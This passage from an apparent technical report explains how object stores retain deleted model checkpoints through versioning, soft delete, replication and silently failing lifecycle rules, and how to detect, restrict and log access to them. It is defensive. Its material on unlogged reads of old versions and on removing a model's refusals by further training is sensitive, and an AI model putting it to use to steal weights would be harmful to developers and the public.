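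The owner pays the normal storage rate for soft-deleted objects. *Managing Cloud Storage soft delete at scale* (Noer and Roth, 2024) points out that an object deleted after an hour is billed for that hour plus seven days. The same applies to rotated checkpoints. In the earlier 60-day run, each checkpoint would be visible for about 6 hours and soft-deleted for 168, so the bucket would hold about 29 times as much data as its listing shows. At $0.02 per gigabyte per month, the price in Google's cost example, the 1,180 TB of soft-deleted data would cost about $23,500 a month.

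With a 90-day window, all 717 deleted checkpoints would still be in the bucket at the end of the 60-day run. An administrator who noticed the bill that day could set the window to zero, but this would not remove the 10,000 TB already there.

### Versioning on top of soft delete

If a Google bucket also has versioning on, a deleted object goes through two hidden stages. Google identifies each version by a generation number, which works like S3's version ID. Suppose a lifecycle rule deletes noncurrent versions after seven days, and the soft delete window is also seven days. Ignoring processing delays, a checkpoint that the training job deletes on 1 March goes through these stages:

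| Date | What happens | State of the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The job deletes the live object | Noncurrent, and readable by generation number |
| 8 March | The lifecycle rule deletes the noncurrent version | Soft-deleted, so a user can list or restore it but not read it |
| 15 March | The soft delete window ends | Permanently deleted |

The example job would have about 168 deleted checkpoints (roughly 2,350 TB) in storage at any time instead of 84. Without the lifecycle rule, the object would stay noncurrent indefinitely and the soft delete window would never start. In Google Cloud, a delete request that includes the live version's generation number skips the noncurrent stage, but with soft delete on, the data should still stay for the seven days.

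Lifecycle rules can't shorten the second stage, because Google doesn't apply them to soft-deleted objects. This exemption follows from the purpose of soft delete, which protects against mistakes such as a badly written lifecycle rule. Without the exemption, an attacker who could change a bucket's settings could add a one-day rule to destroy the recoverable copies.

### Renames, temporary files and buckets without soft delete

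Renaming an object by copying it and deleting the original leaves the original soft-deleted, so a renamed checkpoint uses twice its size in storage for the next week. Google recommends its `objects.move` request instead, which renames the object without copying it. Orbax's option to move old checkpoints aside before deleting them could also leave extra copies if the move works by copying.

Soft delete isn't available in buckets that use Rapid Bucket, Google's high-speed single-zone storage. It also doesn't cover the parts of a multipart upload sent through Google's XML interface, which resembles S3's.

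Google advises customers to keep temporary objects in buckets with soft delete off. Its examples include data from workloads with frequent writes and deletions, and data whose accidental loss wouldn't affect production. Routine checkpoints fit the first description. They fit the second less well during a run, when losing the newest checkpoint could mean repeating hours of training. Noer and Roth suggest weighing the data's importance, the protection it already has and the cost of adding more. By that test, a team that saves checkpoints to several places can reasonably turn soft delete off for rotated checkpoints and leave it on for a separate bucket of final weights.

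An organization can also use a tag to set the default window for all its new buckets to anywhere from 7 to 90 days, or to turn soft delete off by default. Whoever creates a bucket can still choose a different window.

### Versioning and soft delete on Azure

Azure calls an object a blob and a bucket a container. Containers belong to a storage account, and an administrator sets versioning and soft delete for the whole account, so a team that wants different settings for its checkpoints needs a separate account.

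Azure's versioning is off by default, according to Cloudaware, a cloud management company. Microsoft turns on soft delete by default for accounts created in the Azure web portal but not for those created with PowerShell or Azure's command-line tool, so an engineering team that creates its accounts by script may not have it. Soft delete can be set to keep deleted data for 1 to 365 days, and Microsoft's sample template sets it to 7.

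The two settings combine in a way that is easy to get wrong:

| Settings on the account | Overwrite | Delete without a version ID |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Replaces the data | Removes the data |
| Soft delete only | Keeps the old data as a soft-deleted snapshot until the window ends | Keeps the blob soft-deleted until the window ends |
| Versioning only | Keeps the old data as a previous version, with no time limit | Turns the current version into a previous version, with no time limit |
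| Both | Same as versioning only | Same as versioning only |

Azure calls a noncurrent version a "previous version". When a blob is deleted, Azure doesn't add a delete marker, so the blob has no current version.

When Azure blob versioning and soft delete are both on, an ordinary delete doesn't start the soft delete window. Microsoft's *Blob versioning* explains that the window starts only when someone deletes a previous version. If an account has a seven-day window and an administrator later turns on versioning, checkpoints that used to disappear a week after rotation will stay as hidden previous versions until someone deletes them or sets up a lifecycle policy. Microsoft recommends turning on both settings and using a lifecycle policy to remove old versions.

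A training job may also lack permission to delete previous versions of its weights. Azure's built-in Storage Blob Data Contributor role can delete a current version, but deleting a previous version requires the Storage Blob Data Owner role. Unlike S3, Azure lets an administrator turn versioning off again, but existing versions stay in the account.

In an account with soft delete only, Azure saves a hidden snapshot every time a job overwrites a checkpoint. Microsoft notes that Azure's resource logs don't record the snapshot, so they would show only the overwrite. Azure bills all soft-deleted data at the same rate as live data.

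Azure's protection has a few gaps. If only soft delete is enabled, overwriting a blob in the archive tier, Azure's cheapest storage, permanently destroys the old data. Accounts with a hierarchical namespace, which gives them real folders, don't support versioning, and their soft delete doesn't retain data replaced by ordinary overwrites. Programs can also set expiry dates on blobs in these accounts, and soft delete doesn't retain blobs that expire this way. This is useful for routine checkpoints, because they are deleted on schedule without a further waiting period.

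### Removing a soft-deleted blob early

Azure allows users to permanently delete a soft-deleted version or snapshot before its retention period ends. An administrator must first enable permanent delete for the storage account. A user can then send a delete request that identifies the version or snapshot and includes the parameter `deletetype=permanent`. Azure doesn't accept this parameter for a soft-deleted blob without a version ID, which is what remains after a deletion if the account has only soft delete enabled.

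Most programs reach Azure's store through code packages called client libraries. According to Microsoft, these libraries can't permanently delete anything while soft delete is on, so a cleanup script has to send the request directly to Azure's web API.

LuisFilipe (2022), in *Azure Storage*, a post by a Microsoft engineer, gives a script for a different method that also works on ordinary blobs:

1. Turn off soft delete for the account and wait 30 seconds.
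2. Restore the soft-deleted blobs.
3. Delete them again, this time permanently.
4. Turn soft delete back on.

While the script runs, the old weights are live again and soft delete is off for every other container in the account, which is a good reason to keep checkpoints in their own account. The method wouldn't work on Google Cloud because restoring an object there leaves the soft-deleted original in place.

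Azure's response to a delete request includes a header, `x-ms-delete-type-permanent`, which is `true` if Azure permanently deleted the blob and `false` if it soft-deleted it. A cleanup script can record this header for each file. The status code doesn't distinguish the two cases, because Azure returns 202 for any successful delete.

Deleting a whole container doesn't necessarily remove its contents either. Microsoft (2021) announced a separate soft delete for containers. In accounts created through the portal, it is on by default and keeps deleted containers recoverable for seven days.

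### Azure's object replication

Azure can copy blobs in the background from one storage account to another, much as S3 copies between buckets. Both accounts must have versioning on, and an administrator can't turn it off while the replication policy exists. A source account can replicate to at most two destinations. By default, Azure copies only blobs created after the replication rule, but an administrator can include older ones.

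After an ordinary delete, Azure turns the current version into a previous version in the source account, then automatically does the same in the destination account. The source and destination listings therefore match more closely than in S3, whose current replication format normally leaves the replica visible. The weights still remain in both Azure accounts as previous versions. Microsoft is less clear about what happens at the destination when someone deletes a previous version by its ID, so a team should check the destination account.

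That check is harder on Azure than on S3 because Azure gives each replica a new version ID, so an administrator can't search the destination for the ID recorded at the source. If the destination has an immutability policy, which blocks changes and deletions for a set period, a delete can succeed at the source but fail to replicate.

Replication time depends on blob size. Customers can pay for priority replication, which copies 99.0 percent of objects within 15 minutes if both accounts are on the same continent and the workload qualifies. Azure also reports how many operations and bytes are waiting to be replicated, sorted by age from under 5 minutes to over 24 hours. For storage accounts created since 15 December 2023, Azure by default blocks replication to an account in another organization's directory, which makes it harder to copy weights out of the company this way.

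### Stores that accept S3 requests

Many AI clusters use object stores that accept the same requests as S3, so existing tools work unchanged. On CoreWeave, versioning is off in new buckets, and the service doesn't automatically replicate a bucket to another zone or create off-site backups. A simple delete in a new bucket therefore removes the object. CoreWeave also caches recently read objects on the machines in the cluster, so a copy of a checkpoint may exist there for a time.

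With versioning on, CoreWeave's lifecycle rules treat old versions as S3's do. CoreWeave's *Configure bucket lifecycle policies* explains this, but its sample configuration for AI training expires everything under `checkpoints/` after 14 days and has no action for noncurrent versions. The sample works for an unversioned bucket, but in a versioned one it would hide every checkpoint after 14 days without deleting any.

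Tigris, an S3-compatible object store, added soft delete in June 2026. According to Tigris' *Soft Delete*, customers turn it on for each bucket and choose a window of 7 to 90 days. Unlike Google, Tigris lets customers purge soft-deleted versions at any time, one by one. Each deletion of a key creates a separate recoverable version, so a job that saved and deleted `latest` three times would leave three versions to purge.

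*Extending immutability* (Iaso, 2026) describes how Tigris retains deleted objects. Tigris stores an object's metadata, which records its name and where its data is, separately from the data. Deleting the object moves the metadata to a second table that ordinary listings don't include. Tigris only erases data that no metadata points to, so an entry in the second table keeps the weights in storage. To list these entries, a program has to add a Tigris-specific header to S3's version-listing request, and standard S3 tools wouldn't normally send that header.

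Tigris buckets can also have snapshots, which record the bucket's contents at a given moment. On a bucket with snapshots enabled, a simple delete adds a delete marker and keeps earlier versions available, even with soft delete on. Tigris' *Snapshots* notes that deletions in the live bucket don't affect earlier snapshots, and that removing an object from a snapshot requires permanently deleting that specific version.

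Other vendors document the same basic behavior with some differences:

- **MinIO** stores every version in full. MinIO's *Object Versioning* gives the example of a 1 GB log file that grows by 100 MB a day, with a new upload each day. After ten days, the bucket holds more than 14 GB for that one object. MinIO's *Object Locking and Immutability* adds that creating a bucket with object locking automatically turns on versioning, so a team may have old versions without ever having chosen to keep them.
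- **Dell** has a support article, Dell's *ECS*, for customers whose expiry rule didn't remove old versions from the company's storage appliance. The cause and the remedy are the same as on S3.
- **Oracle** uses delete markers in the same way on its Private Cloud Appliance, according to Oracle's *Object Versioning*.

### Lifecycle rules that did nothing

An S3-compatible store may accept lifecycle settings without carrying them out correctly. CoreWeave's *Delete cold objects*, a guide to removing unused data, deletes versions by ID instead of relying on a lifecycle filter to match noncurrent versions, because the filter's behavior "varies between S3 implementations and can silently do nothing". CoreWeave doesn't name the implementations, but published fault reports show that lifecycle rules can fail without an error.

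The clearest case involves Ceph, open-source storage software that many organizations run on their own machines. Ceph splits each bucket's index into shards, and resharding adds more of them so the index can handle more objects. Tejas (2021), in *[RGW]: Post manual reshard, LC not processing on versioned bucket*, reported a test on Red Hat's edition of Ceph. The tester uploaded 2,500 files to a versioned bucket, resharded it from 11 shards to 31, and uploaded a second version of each file. A lifecycle rule should then have deleted the noncurrent versions after one day, but Ceph marked the lifecycle run as complete without deleting anything.

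Red Hat traced the fault to a logic error that disabled lifecycle processing when a bucket was resharded. The test used release 16.2.0-4, and Red Hat fixed the problem in 16.2.8-11 in August 2022, nearly 15 months after the report. The fault matters for checkpoints because their buckets can hold so many objects. At 27,000 files per checkpoint, the 720 saves in the earlier example would produce more than 19 million files, and a bucket that grows to that size is likely to need resharding.

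A user named Alex described a similar symptom in Ceph 14.2.9 on the Ceph mailing list. Noncurrent versions were still in the bucket long after a three-day rule should have removed them. The message doesn't establish a cause, so it is weaker evidence of a software fault.

Kunal (2023), in *Noobaa buckets not deleting objects as per Lifecycle settings*, reported a broader failure in NooBaa, the object gateway in Red Hat's OpenShift Data Foundation. Version 4.11.5 accepted and stored a rule to expire backups after one day, but never deleted any backups. Red Hat closed the report as "WONTFIX" within half an hour.

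In both the Ceph test and the NooBaa case, the configuration looked correct. A team that uses an S3-compatible store can test its rule by overwriting and deleting a few small files, then checking the version listing several days later. The team should repeat the test after a major upgrade or a reshard.

### How the stores compare

The table shows the usual defaults for new buckets or accounts. "Early purge" means removing a deleted object's data before any waiting period ends, assuming no lock applies.

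| Store and setting | Default state | Default window | Early purge | What removes old versions or deleted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3, versioning | Off | No time limit | Yes, by version ID | A permanent delete or noncurrent-version expiration |
| Google Cloud, soft delete | On | 7 days | No | The end of the window |
| Google Cloud, versioning | Off | No time limit | Not while soft delete is on | A delete by generation number or a lifecycle rule, followed by the soft delete window |
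| Azure, soft delete | On if created in the portal, off if created by PowerShell or command line | 7 days in Microsoft's template | Versions and snapshots only, unless soft delete is first turned off | The end of the window |
| Azure, versioning | Off | No time limit | Yes, if permanent delete is enabled | A delete by version ID or a lifecycle policy, followed by any soft delete window |
| CoreWeave, versioning | Off | No time limit | Yes, by version ID | A permanent delete or noncurrent-version expiration |
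| Tigris, soft delete | Off | 7 days once enabled | Yes, one version at a time | The end of the window or a purge |
| Ceph, versioning | Off | No time limit | Yes, by version ID | A permanent delete or noncurrent-version expiration, which failed after resharding in some releases |
| MinIO, versioning | Off, unless the bucket is created with object locking | No time limit | Yes, by version ID | A permanent delete or a lifecycle rule |

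## Why retained checkpoints go unnoticed

An engineer who wants to check that checkpoint rotation is working usually looks at the bucket's listing or the training log, and neither shows the old versions. The monthly bill includes the cost of storing them but doesn't list it separately.

### Different totals for the same bucket

The S3 console has an action called "Calculate total size". It counts only the current version of each object and leaves out unfinished uploads, according to AWS's *How do I calculate the total size of an Amazon S3 bucket*. CloudWatch records a daily bucket size that includes both, and so does Storage Lens, AWS's dashboard of storage statistics. For the earlier 60-day run with no expiry, the tools would show roughly these figures on the last day:

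| Tool | What it counts | Total shown |
|---|---|---|
| Console, "Calculate total size" | Current versions only | 38 TB |
| CloudWatch, `BucketSizeBytes` | Everything, as one figure | 10,080 TB |
| Storage Lens, "Total storage" | Everything, with separate figures for old versions | 9,170 TB |

The last two differ only in their units. According to AWS's *Why is there a discrepancy in storage and size metrics*, the console and Storage Lens convert bytes in steps of 1,024 and CloudWatch in steps of 1,000, so the same data looks about 9 percent smaller in the console and Storage Lens. A small gap between the console and CloudWatch is therefore normal, but a much larger one means the bucket contains old versions or unfinished uploads.

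AWS's page on bucket size also says that readers can't calculate the total while versioning is on, and tells them to turn it off first. This is poor advice, since suspending versioning doesn't remove the old versions and the console still won't count them. CloudWatch and Storage Lens give the full total with versioning on.

Even someone who notices that the total hasn't fallen may blame a slow experiment tracker instead of versioning, because W&B's *Manage bucket storage and costs* gives no deadline for removing deleted files from the bucket.

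### What the bill shows

AWS's billing guide lists storage as a single type of charge, which depends on size, time and storage class. The usage report is more detailed, with codes for the kinds of storage and request, but AWS lists no field in it for noncurrent versions.

At about $23 per terabyte per month, the 42 TB visible in the listing would cost about $970 a month, and the 10,000 TB of hidden data would cost about $230,000. Enterprise Storage Forum gives volume prices for AWS's Ohio region of $23 per terabyte for the first 50 TB, $22 for the next 450 TB and $21 beyond that, which would lower the monthly cost of the hidden data to about $211,000.

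Whether anyone notices the retained checkpoints depends on the rest of the bill. If the run uses 4,000 accelerators at a hypothetical $2 an hour each, sixty days of computing would cost $11.5 million. The hidden data, growing steadily from nothing to 10,000 TB over the same period, would add about $230,000, or 2 percent. After the run ends, the storage charge continues at $230,000 a month, or nearly $2.8 million a year. By then the team has probably started another run, so the old checkpoints are again a small part of a large bill.

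Storage costs may rival or exceed computing costs for teams that run many small experiments and keep the results for years, but they don't for a large training run. Mungara, in *Orphaned MLflow Training Artifacts and Model Checkpoints in Object Storage*, a guide from the cloud-cost company PointFive, writes that machine-learning storage costs commonly grow to that level, but gives no figures.

Storage cost is also a poor guide to security risk. A thief needs only one copy of the trillion-parameter model's weights, which takes up 2 TB and costs about $46 a month to store. A finance team looking for waste would find the 10,000 TB long before it found a single copy.

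### Documented cases

Several companies and engineers have published accounts of data that stayed unnoticed in object storage for months or years, though none of these cases involves frontier model weights.

The closest match to checkpoint rotation comes from SnapShooter, a backup service that deletes a customer's oldest backup after making a new one. A customer complained that its S3 bill was rising by about £15 every month, although it had added no new backups. SnapShooter's records showed 160 GB in the bucket, and so did an ordinary listing, but the bill corresponded to about 5.3 TB, and the bucket was growing by about 750 GB a month. The customer had versioning on, so S3 had kept every backup that SnapShooter deleted. The records and the listing covered only current versions, so both missed these backups.

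At that rate, the hidden data had been building up for about seven months. A lifecycle rule for noncurrent versions removed it and saved the customer about $109 a month. SnapShooter also suggests turning versioning off as a simpler fix and warns that this can delete old versions, but S3 would have kept all 5 TB. The customer noticed the problem because £15 stood out on a small bill, which it wouldn't on an AI company's.

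Lapish's *Careful Provisioning of Storage and Object Versioning in Google Cloud* describes a team building a data warehouse that also thought it was clearing out old objects by deleting them, while versioning kept them all. After the team corrected the setting, costs in its non-production environment fell by 60 percent.

Some leftover data costs too little to stand out on a bill. The unfinished uploads that Thorne found during his migration consisted of about 25,000 parts and cost about 22 cents a month to store. He had never really considered what happened to failed uploads, and he found these only because the old and new buckets didn't match.

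The 17 million leftover delete markers were harder to find. They made up almost a tenth of the bucket's entries, but nobody had known they were there. Thorne compared a random sample of 10,000 objects between the two buckets, expecting about 1,000 to be missing, but all of them had arrived. He then turned on a report listing everything in the bucket and found the markers by searching for keys whose only entry was a delete marker.

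Leftover references, like versioning, can keep forgotten data in storage. Tinybird's *Hunting orphan objects* describes how the company, which runs large databases on object storage, found several petabytes of unused data. Several database servers can share one stored file, and the software deletes the file only when no server refers to it. When Tinybird removed a server, some of its references stayed behind, so the software never deleted the files they pointed to. Deleting those files cut the storage bill by about 45 percent.

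The cleanup also deleted data that customers' databases still needed. Tinybird's program first made a list of every file in use, then treated anything not on the list as garbage. On some runs the first step timed out without an error, so the list was incomplete. Tinybird recovered everything from backups, but this was much more complicated than its engineers had expected. An administrator who finds thousands of unlabeled checkpoints similarly risks deleting some that are still needed, and leaving them alone is easier in the short term.

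There is one well-documented case from machine learning. In *Clean up S3 with Batch Operations, Tags and Lifecycle policies, they said*, de Paolis describes a bucket for model training that his team inherited. It held about 80 TB in 220 million files, cost around €1,500 a month, and had gone untouched for months. Nobody from the original team was left, and de Paolis came across the bucket while browsing Storage Lens. The files seem to have been data for a model to evaluate, not weights.

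Every file had an "Expires" date, so the original developers had apparently meant the files to be temporary. They probably thought S3 would delete the files on that date, but the setting only controls how long web browsers and other caches may reuse a copy. The new team couldn't delete everything, because an old spreadsheet listed about 155,000 groups of files that the project still needed. The team eventually cut the bucket to about 25 TB. Because of a mistake in the first attempt, it had to tag more than 200 million files. The whole cleanup cost about $1,800, more than a month's bill for the storage it was meant to save.

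### The people who enable versioning and the people who run the jobs

In a large company, the researcher who sets up a training run may not be the person who decides whether its bucket has versioning. An AWS blog post shows administrators how to turn versioning on automatically in any bucket that lacks it. This gives the security team protection against accidental deletion across the company. The training job keeps running without errors, so the researcher has no reason to learn that the job's deletes now only hide files, and a third team may pay the storage bill.

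Mungara points out that checkpoints stay in storage when someone abandons an experiment or changes jobs. Whoever inherits the bucket then has nobody to ask what the checkpoints are.

CoreWeave argues in *Slash Storage Costs up to 75% With Automated Usage-Based Billing Levels* that old checkpoints are also worth keeping on purpose, because deleting them loses data for future training, leaves gaps in audit records and risks removing something critical by mistake. CoreWeave sells storage, so it has an interest in this advice, though Tinybird's experience shows that the risk of mistaken deletion is real. A team that keeps checkpoints for these reasons should keep them as visible objects with a named owner, since old versions behind delete markers are no use as an archive if nobody knows about them.

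Marin handles the split between teams by tying lifecycle rules in its shared buckets to folder names, so anything saved under `tmp/ttl=3d/` expires three days after it is written. Researchers choose a lifetime by choosing a folder, and the people who run the buckets maintain the rules in one place. In a versioned S3 bucket, each rule would also need an action to expire noncurrent versions.

### Configuration checks that a bucket can pass

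Many companies rely on automated checks to find badly configured buckets. AWS's *Security Hub CSPM controls for Amazon S3* lists the checks in AWS's own security service, and several of them encourage settings that keep deleted data:

| Check | What the bucket needs to pass | Effect on old checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| S3.14 | Versioning enabled | Simple deletes only hide them |
| S3.7 | Replication to another region | A second bucket holds copies |
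| S3.15 | Object Lock enabled | Nobody can suspend versioning |
| S3.20 | MFA delete enabled | Lifecycle rules can't run |
| S3.10 | If versioned, a lifecycle configuration | None guaranteed |

S3.7 also fails the destination bucket unless that bucket replicates to another region. AWS tells customers to suppress this result if they don't need another copy, but an administrator who just wants a clean report could instead make a third copy of every checkpoint.

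AWS's S3.10 check should catch old versions, but a versioned bucket fails it only if the bucket has no lifecycle configuration at all. AWS's accompanying guidance recommends moving noncurrent versions to cheaper storage or expiring them, but the check doesn't test for either, and its underlying rule, *s3-version-lifecycle-policy-check*, has no setting for noncurrent versions. A bucket whose only lifecycle rule aborts unfinished uploads would therefore pass even if it held 10,000 TB of hidden checkpoints. S3.13, a similar check for all buckets, lets an administrator require a particular expiration time, but it counts that time from an object's creation and has no setting for noncurrent versions either.

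S3.10 and S3.20 also conflict, because S3.10 requires lifecycle rules and S3.20 requires MFA delete, and a bucket can't have both. AWS partly avoids this by not applying S3.20 to buckets with lifecycle rules. A bucket that passes S3.20 must fail S3.10, and an administrator who knows why may well suppress the S3.10 warning.

Third-party checks vary in strictness. The query in Turbot's *S3 buckets with versioning enabled should have lifecycle policies configured* looks for any enabled lifecycle rule, so a bucket can pass even if no rule expires noncurrent versions. Aqua Security's *S3 Versioned Buckets Lifecycle Configuration* describes a stricter check that requires a policy for noncurrent objects. A company writing its own check should look for an enabled rule that expires noncurrent versions, covers the folder where checkpoints are saved, and doesn't retain a set number of versions per key.

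### Storage Lens

AWS sets up a default Storage Lens dashboard for every account and updates it daily. The free metrics in AWS's *Amazon S3 Storage Lens metrics glossary* include the three most useful for finding hidden checkpoints:

- **Noncurrent version bytes** measures the data in old versions.
- **Delete marker object count** shows how many delete markers have built up.
- **Incomplete multipart upload bytes** measures the parts of unfinished uploads, with a separate figure for those more than seven days old.

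AWS's *Using Amazon S3 Storage Lens to optimize your storage costs* suggests a rough threshold: an account may be storing too many versions if they make up more than 10 percent of its data. This threshold doesn't work well for checkpoints. In the 60-day run, old versions would make up over 99 percent of the bucket without expiry and about 97 percent with a working seven-day rule, so the bucket would exceed the threshold either way. Across a whole account, hidden checkpoints can fall below it. If the company also stored 100,000 TB of training data, the 10,000 TB of hidden checkpoints would be only 9 percent of the total.

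The trend in a single bucket is more informative, because noncurrent bytes level off during a run only if a rule is removing old versions. The free tier keeps 14 days of history, which is long enough to show the leveling off under a seven-day rule but not a 30-day one. The paid tier keeps 15 months and also counts the rules in each bucket that expire noncurrent versions. A count of zero is a clear warning, but a bucket with a rule may still retain checkpoints that the rule's filter doesn't match.

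Storage Lens leaves out objects that have expired but that S3 hasn't yet removed. If the removal queue is slow, its count of noncurrent bytes can fall to zero while the weights are still in the bucket.

### Inventory reports

S3 Inventory lists a bucket's contents daily or weekly, including expired objects awaiting removal, but it lists all versions only if an administrator configures it to. AWS's *Cataloging and analyzing your data with S3 Inventory* warns that the first report can take up to 48 hours and that any report may miss very recent changes.

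Each row of the report describes one version or delete marker. The optional fields include the size, the version ID and whether the version is the latest. To find hidden checkpoints, an administrator can load the report into a database tool and run this query:

The query selects every row that is neither the latest version nor a delete marker and groups the rows by training run, using the first part of the key. For each run, it adds up the sizes and counts the rows, then sorts the runs by total size, largest first.

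For the 60-day run with no expiry, the query would show about 19.4 million files under `run7`, totaling about 10,000 TB. It wouldn't include current objects in a `trash/` folder, so the administrator should also total the current objects in each folder. Unfinished uploads need a separate check, in Storage Lens or with `aws s3api list-multipart-uploads`.

The report costs very little. De Paolis paid about 60 cents to list 220 million objects. At the same rate, listing every version and delete marker from the 60-day run would cost about 10 cents.

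Teams that want faster answers have two other options on S3. AWS's *S3 Metadata live inventory tables schema* describes a searchable table of a bucket's objects that normally updates within an hour, for an extra charge. S3 can also send a notification when someone deletes an object, with different event names for a permanent delete and a new delete marker. An engineer who turns these on for a short test run would learn from the first rotated checkpoint whether deletion removes the data.

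Google Cloud's standard storage metrics separate live, noncurrent, soft-deleted and multipart data. Google Cloud also reports the number of bytes deleted from each bucket, which lets a team estimate how much data soft delete would retain before turning it on.

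## Who can read a hidden version, and what versioning protects

S3 has separate permissions for current and old versions, so a company can let a training job manage its checkpoints without letting it read or destroy versions hidden by a delete marker. If a loosely written policy grants both sets of permissions, anyone who can download the current checkpoint can also download all the old ones.

### Separate rights for current and old versions

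AWS's *Required permissions for Amazon S3 API operations* lists the permission that each request needs. Six of them matter most for hidden checkpoints:

| Action | Permission |
|---|---|
| Read the current version | `s3:GetObject` |
| Read a version by its ID | `s3:GetObjectVersion` |
| List current objects | `s3:ListBucket` |
| List all versions and delete markers | `s3:ListBucketVersions` |
| Simple delete, which adds a delete marker | `s3:DeleteObject` |
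| Permanent delete | `s3:DeleteObjectVersion` |

According to AWS's *GetObject*, a read request that names a version ID needs only `s3:GetObjectVersion`, and one without an ID needs only `s3:GetObject`, so neither permission includes the other. Copying an old version to another location also requires `s3:GetObjectVersion`, so a policy that denies this permission blocks both downloads and copies of old versions.

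Some permissions have side effects that a policy's author could miss. A role with `s3:DeleteObjectVersion` can permanently delete a delete marker, which makes the version behind it current again and readable with only `s3:GetObject`. A role that shouldn't read old versions therefore shouldn't have `s3:DeleteObjectVersion` either. A role with `s3:PutLifecycleConfiguration` can set a lifecycle rule that removes old versions, even if the role has no delete permission. Training jobs don't need to change bucket settings, so they can do without that permission.

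If a team encrypts its checkpoints with a key that it manages in AWS's key service, a reader needs permission to use the key (`kms:Decrypt`) as well as the S3 permissions. That key permission covers both old and current versions if they use the same key.

### A broad policy and a narrow one

A policy that allows `s3:*` on a bucket and its objects grants all six permissions, plus control of the bucket's settings. Narrower wildcards can also grant more access than their names suggest. The read-only wildcards `s3:Get*` and `s3:List*` cover old versions as well as current ones. In the earlier 60-day run with no expiry, a researcher with both could download all 720 checkpoints, although an ordinary listing would show only three. `s3:DeleteObject*` allows permanent deletes as well as simple ones.

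This policy gives a training job what it needs to save, resume and rotate checkpoints in a versioned bucket:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:ListBucket",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-checkpoints"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": [
        "s3:GetObject",
        "s3:PutObject",
        "s3:DeleteObject",
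        "s3:AbortMultipartUpload"
      ],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-checkpoints/run7/*"
    }
  ]
}
```

The policy has two statements because listing applies to the bucket and the other actions apply to objects. The job can read its latest checkpoint after a crash and hide older ones with simple deletes. It can't list, read or permanently delete old versions, so a lifecycle rule has to remove them. Without the listing permission, S3 returns 403 (Access Denied) instead of 404 (Not Found) for a missing object, which could break a job that checks whether a checkpoint exists.

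The policy protects old data only while versioning is enabled.

AWS adds together all the policies that apply to a role, so a second, broader policy could still give the job access to old versions. An explicit "Deny" overrides any "Allow", so a security team can add one to the bucket policy that blocks `s3:GetObjectVersion` and `s3:DeleteObjectVersion` for everyone except a small recovery role.

A replica's bucket has its own policy, so reading the replica may require fewer permissions than reading the original. A checkpoint hidden at the source is usually still a current object at the destination, where anyone with plain `s3:GetObject` can download it. Old checkpoints that a script has moved to a `trash/` folder are usually current objects too, so the same permission is enough to download them.

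### Which reads leave a record

AWS's logging service, CloudTrail, doesn't record downloads by default. It does record bucket-level actions, such as a change to a lifecycle configuration, and shows the last 90 days of them, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*. Reads, uploads and deletions of objects are "data events", which CloudTrail records only if an administrator turns on logging for them and pays for it, according to AWS's *Logging data events*.

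CloudTrail data events record only activity that happens after they are turned on. If a company finds a two-year-old checkpoint behind a delete marker and data events were off, it can't use CloudTrail to find out whether anyone downloaded the checkpoint.

With data events on, each record includes who made the request, the IP address it came from and whether the person used multi-factor authentication. AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 2* says records typically arrive within 5 minutes and cost $0.10 per 100,000 events. If each file takes one request, recording a download of a 27,000-file checkpoint costs less than 3 cents. Recording the uploads of the 60-day run's 19.4 million files would cost about $19 at one request per file, or many times more if the software uploads each file in parts. A team can limit the cost by recording only certain operations, but should include copies as well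 as downloads. CloudTrail also records the request's parameters, which should include the version ID. A team can check this by downloading an old version of a test file.

S3's other logging system, server access logging, is cheaper but less dependable. AWS charges for storing these logs in a bucket but not for delivering them. Records usually arrive within a few hours, but AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging* warns that some may arrive very late or never, so a missing record doesn't prove that nobody read a checkpoint.

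These logs do make reads of old versions easy to find. AWS's *Log format in CloudWatch Logs* lists a `version_id` field for each record that S3 sends to CloudWatch. The field is empty in AWS's sample record of an ordinary download, so an investigator can search for downloads where it is filled in. This search would miss downloads of a replica or a file in `trash/`, because those are current objects and can be requested without a version ID.

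AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3* recommends CloudTrail for recording activity on objects. CloudTrail can send its logs to another account, where an intruder who controls only the training account can't reach them, and digital signatures make it possible to detect altered log files. A trail (a CloudTrail logging configuration) that covers a single region won't record reads of a replica in another region. A trail that covers all the company's regions and accounts avoids this gap.

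### What a thief gains from an old checkpoint

RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights lists 38 ways to steal them. It classes both less secure copies and misconfigured systems as ways to bypass the main security system. The experts it consulted disagreed relatively little about how feasible conventional digital attacks like these are, and much more about physical break-ins and spying.

RAND assumes that the size of frontier models makes theft easier to monitor or prevent. Copying 2 TB of weights produces a lot of network traffic, but that helps only if someone is monitoring the traffic or logging reads of the bucket.

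RAND recommends centralizing copies of the weights on a few monitored systems. This limits the number of places to protect but not the number of copies, so each copy a developer destroys still leaves one fewer to find and guard. To protect against insiders, RAND also recommends giving fewer people access to the weights and requiring those people to use software that limits copying. A researcher who can download old versions directly from a bucket can bypass that software.

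A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extends this framework to the research ideas behind models. It treats weights as easier to secure because developers can centralize them on secured servers, whereas ideas also exist in documents, conversations and people's heads. The comparison is fair for weights the developer knows about, but a forgotten replica is outside those servers.

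An old checkpoint's value depends partly on when the job saved it. In the 60-day run, the job saved the last 72 checkpoints after about 90 percent or more of the training, so some are probably close to the finished model in ability. A rule that expires old versions after seven days greatly reduces the number of copies, but it removes the least valuable ones first. On the last day of the run, the bucket would still hold 84 old checkpoints, all saved after at least 88 percent of the training. The copies most worth stealing would therefore remain for about a week after the run ends.

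Developers usually train a language model on a large body of text before they train it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. An attacker might also want a checkpoint from before that second stage because it has no trained refusals. It would save a skilled attacker some work, but it probably isn't more dangerous than the finished model. Someone with the finished weights can remove most refusals with a modest amount of further training, and the earlier checkpoint is harder to use because it hasn't learned to follow instructions.

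The added risk also depends on what else the thief could reach:

- **The same weights are live in the same bucket.** Someone who can read the old version can probably read the current one too, so the hidden copy adds little. It adds more if the live model has extra protection, such as a separate encryption key.
- **The developer meant the model to be gone.** A laboratory might delete a model because it turned out to be dangerous, or because a contract required it. If a hidden version survives, it may be the only copy left, and all the remaining theft risk comes from it.
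- **A replica sits in an account with weaker controls.** The thief can ignore the well-protected original. The risk then depends on the weaker account, which may have more users and no record of reads.

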